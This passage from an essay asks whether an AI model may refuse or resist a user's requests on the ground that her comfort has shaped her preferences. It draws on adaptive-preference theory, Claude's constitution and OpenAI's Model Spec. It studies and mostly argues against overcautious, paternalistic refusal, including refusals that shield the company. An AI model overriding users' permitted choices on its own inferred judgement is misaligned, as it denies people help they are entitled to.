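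*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, applies an imagined form of the test, in which acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The tax return seems to be the same sort of request. Claude can apply this standard during a conversation, so it is far more practical than a month's trial. But Claude has to guess what someone would think on reflection, and if it guesses wrong, the person may never find out.

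Kanwal and Tran wait for the person's own verdict. Let τ be everything that happens while she uses the system, including changes in what she believes and wants. Let θ_T be her preferences at the end, and let D measure how strongly she would then wish that things had gone differently. The system's conduct is acceptable only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of regret that we are willing to tolerate. The obvious weakness is that the system has helped to shape the person who judges it. An assistant that had made the woman content with total dependence would get a perfect score.

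To prevent this, Kanwal and Tran also limit influence. They compare a person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, and cap both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Whether an assistant exceeds a cap therefore depends on the baseline. In an invented example, the woman's willingness to write her own letters is 2 out of 10. It would be 7 if she had never had an assistant, and it would rise to 6 if the assistant stopped writing them. The cap on the gap at any moment is 3. If the baseline is a life without an assistant, the assistant has already exceeded the cap, because the gap is 5. If the baseline is her present life, the assistant would exceed the cap by refusing to write the letters, because that gap would be 4. Kanwal and Tran don't settle on a baseline. They say the choice depends on context, and that in education the right comparison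 might be a human tutor.

Of the three requests, the letter is best suited to a trial, but the woman's sister is grieving now, so the assistant should write this letter and suggest the trial for later ones. An evening with the tax form would probably be enough to show that she prefers the assistant's help with it. The career request worries critics of comfort most, and it is also the hardest to test, because she cannot live through both choices and compare them. She could practise on something smaller, such as planning a long journey by herself, but enjoying that would not show that she would rather choose her own work.

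### Talking it over first

Khader wants helpers to talk to people before drawing conclusions about them. She calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it starts from a view of what is good for people, and deliberative because the helper works out with them what that means in their own lives. As Robeyns describes it, a development worker who suspects that a group's preferences are adaptive first tries to understand through discussion how those preferences affect the group's basic flourishing. If she still has good reason to suspect this, she tells them, and they look together for a way to change things. Robeyns mentions Ina Conradie, who worked in a similar way with women in a South African township.

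Khader warns that outsiders tend to make three mistakes, and a critic of comfort could easily make all of them:

- They treat an obstacle as a state of mind. The woman may ask the assistant to choose her career because there are more openings than one person could ever read about.
- They misread a trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks catching HIV from her husband because, if she angered him, she could lose her income and her physical safety. She has not stopped caring about her health. In a much milder case, the woman with the assistant may hand over the letter so that she has time to visit her sister.
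- They take a difference for a deprivation. In many families, parents or elders have a large say in what work people do. Someone who grew up in one may see nothing sad about asking for a decision and accepting it.

Khader also thinks that people with adaptive preferences still want their own good in some respects, and that a helper should look for these. For example, the woman might leave her letters and her career to the assistant but still plan her garden two years ahead. A helper who noticed this could ask her what she likes about the garden and whether any job offers something similar.

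The tax return needs little discussion. For the letter, it might be enough to ask what she would like her sister to know. The career decision deserves a long conversation, perhaps several. If she still wants the assistant to decide after that, it has no new reason to refuse her.

Khader's method answers the charges of paternalism, coercion and disrespect as long as people prefer to flourish once they have discussed it. She admits that some do not, and that these cases are hard for her theory. The reviewer suggests in reply that people who go along with oppression help to sustain it and so harm others. That may be a reason to act in some of Khader's cases, but the woman oppresses nobody by letting an assistant pick her job. If she will not change her mind, the helper can either give way, in which case he has only given her advice, or overrule her, which is the paternalism that discussion was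 meant to avoid.

Khader denies that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy, in part because that diagnosis would encourage outsiders to tell people to abandon their values. The reviewer also objects that this draws a conclusion about what people's preferences are like from premises about how we should treat them. That seems right, since it would be rude to tell the woman that she no longer thinks for herself, but that does not make it false. The method does not depend on Khader's denial, because asking her is a sensible way to find out in either case.

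Unlike a development worker, the assistant has known the woman for ten years, can argue for as long as she likes, and will still be running her affairs afterwards. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to admit uncertainty and set out trade-offs, because people come to treat a system that always appears certain as an authority. That would help, but if the assistant's suggestions shaped what she wants, its questions could too.

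### Acting on her own instructions

If the woman and the assistant disagree, someone has to make the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues think that she should, and that she can make it in advance. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her align her immediate actions with her own deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce the goals for her. Some users may want a system that simply follows instructions, and others may choose one that holds them to their long-term aims.

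The woman has given no such instructions, so by this limit the assistant should grant all three requests. If she had said in January that she wanted to write to her family herself this year, the assistant could remind her of this when she asked for the letter. If she had also told it not to write the letter for her, it could refuse. People already bind themselves this way. In Britain, gamblers can bar themselves from online betting for six months or more, and cannot lift the ban early.

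The right response is less clear when an earlier instruction conflicts with a later request. Under OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, a user's later message supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts. "Never write my letters for me" would therefore lapse as soon as the user asked for a letter, but "Remind me that I meant to write my own" would survive, because a reminder does not contradict the request. When it is hard to tell whether the user has changed the subject, the Model Spec has the model lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, while considering how much time has passed. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes it lists concern other matters.

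Putting the later request first is a reasonable default, because an earlier resolution is not wiser just for being older. The case for following the earlier instruction is strongest when the person who gave it foresaw when she would want to cancel it, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. Someone who knows that she always asks for help at eleven at night and always regrets it by breakfast could fairly ask the assistant to wait until morning.

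The larger danger is that developers will not wait for instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an AI system's memory could help it put a user's long-term projects and considered values ahead of impulsive requests, and that such systems could become "curators of the user's flourishing". If the woman has told the assistant about her projects and asked for this, she has agreed to its guidance. If the assistant has inferred them from ten years of messages, she may not be able to tell whether it is guiding her or imposing on her. Askell and colleagues leave a similar gap. Claude usually accepts reliance, but they make an exception when a person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, which respects her instructions. They make another when Claude "can reasonably infer" that dependence is not in her interest, even if she has said nothing.

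The same document also says that users have the right to make decisions about their own lives, and that Claude may voice concerns about an instruction but should still respect the user's wishes. Together, these passages favour raising the matter with the woman over refusing her. Laukkonen and colleagues, however, list it as an open question when a system may resist what a person says she wants for the sake of a long-term good that is only implied.

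### Examining the critic's wants as well

Anyone who distrusts preferences formed in comfort should also distrust preferences formed in hardship, as well as their own preferences. This limit is a demand for consistency and isn't specific to any one author, though Laukkonen and colleagues come close to it when they warn against training AI on "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco". People who have built careers on difficult intellectual work may well overestimate how much everyone else needs it.

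Hardship can distort preferences. Kanwal and Tran report research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, particularly if they had no strong preference beforehand. They also report that people who have put a lot into a failing course of action are more likely to persist with it. Both tendencies could lead a man who wrote letters by hand every Sunday for forty years to believe that handwritten letters matter. Elster's suspicion of wants formed when people have few options also applies more to him than to the woman, who has more options now than he had for most of those years.

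A critic who took this seriously would take the exposure test himself, spending a month with an assistant before suggesting that the woman spend a month without one. He would say beforehand what would change his mind. He would also want the assistant to treat similar people similarly. Suppose a proud old man insists on doing his own tax return, although it takes him a week and makes him irritable. If the assistant would offer him help once and then respect his choice, it should offer the woman an explanation once and then respect her wish to hand her return over.

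The company's motives need the same attention. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the things it must do to achieve its aims. Askell and colleagues worry that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional subject came up might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person it was talking to. When an assistant declines to choose a career for the woman "for your own good", she can't tell whether the refusal is meant to protect her or to protect the company from a lawsuit. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing their rules and the reasons for them, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do to some extent, because outsiders can then compare the stated reasons with what the assistant does.

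Companies can also ask the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited a thousand people to draft principles for a model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where their opinions differed from its policies, though it rejected some proposals.

Outsiders may notice a prejudice that everyone in a company shares, but their own lives have shaped them too. Robeyns points out that when a group with low aspirations chooses a list of important capabilities, it may leave some off because it thinks them unachievable. A public used to comfort could leave out effort because it no longer sees the point. And even if a thousand strangers agreed on how the woman should live, she would not have consented to it.

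Even-handed scrutiny can therefore rule out a bad argument for refusing the three requests, but it cannot justify refusing them. If the critic's wants and the woman's are equally products of their lives, the assistant has no reason to prefer his and should give her what she asked for.

### What the limits allow together

Most of these limits can be used together. A helper can use a short list of basic goods to notice that something may be wrong. A conversation can correct his first impression, and if he is still worried he can suggest a trial. Meanwhile the assistant can explain its work and offer practice, so that the woman keeps the ability to take over. She decides, through her own instructions, whether it may do anything more forceful.

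There are still conflicts. Suppose she tells the assistant in January never to write to her family for her, tries writing the letters herself, and decides in June that she was better off before. The assistant should follow the later decision, because she now has experience she lacked in January. A harder case is someone who orders an assistant to make all of her decisions from now on and to ignore any attempt to cancel the order. Her instruction is clear, but carrying it out would destroy her ability to change her mind, which another of the limits protects. The assistant could reasonably agree to make the decisions but refuse to ignore a cancellation, so that she gets everything she wants today and can still cancel later.

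Circumstances will have shaped the woman's final answer too, including a month of writing letters and a conversation about work. This does not restart the regress, because nobody has to show that her answer is free of influence, and no answer could be. Her answer counts because the matter is hers to decide and she now knows more about it.

The table shows how far each limit would let a helper go without the woman's agreement, and how that limit uses the claim that comfort shaped what she wants.

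| Limit | The most a helper may do without her agreement | Use of the claim that comfort shaped the want |
|---|---|---|
| Basic flourishing | Possibly override her, if she falls below the minimum | None, since the harm is the same whatever caused it |
| Keeping the ability | Explain, and offer practice | A clue to which abilities may be fading |
| Exposure test | Suggest a trial | A reason to make the trial a break from help |
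| Deliberation | Raise the matter | A reason to begin the conversation |
| Her own instructions | Nothing | None |
| Even-handed scrutiny | Nothing | It applies equally to the critic |

Only the first row could justify overriding her, and it would justify overriding anyone else in the same way. If a user ate only when an assistant told her to, a helper would be right to worry whatever the cause, and Dorsey would call the adaptation a red herring.

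The reviewer of Khader's book raises a similar doubt about her original cases. Khader accepts that a rational choice can rest on an adaptive preference, and says that helpers should then change the person's conditions rather than her preference. The reviewer asks why anyone would call such a preference adaptive at all, rather than a choice made under bad conditions. The same question arises for preferences formed under comfort. A helper can explain the tax return, describe some jobs or suggest a month of letter-writing without first deciding that the woman's wants are distorted.

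The claim's one remaining practical use is to help a helper choose between remedies. If the woman wrote to her sister every week until the assistant arrived and then stopped within a month, habit is a likely explanation, and a break might be worth suggesting. If she never wrote to anyone, a break would teach her very little, and a lesson might help more. If she stopped writing because her sister moved in next door, she doesn't need a remedy.
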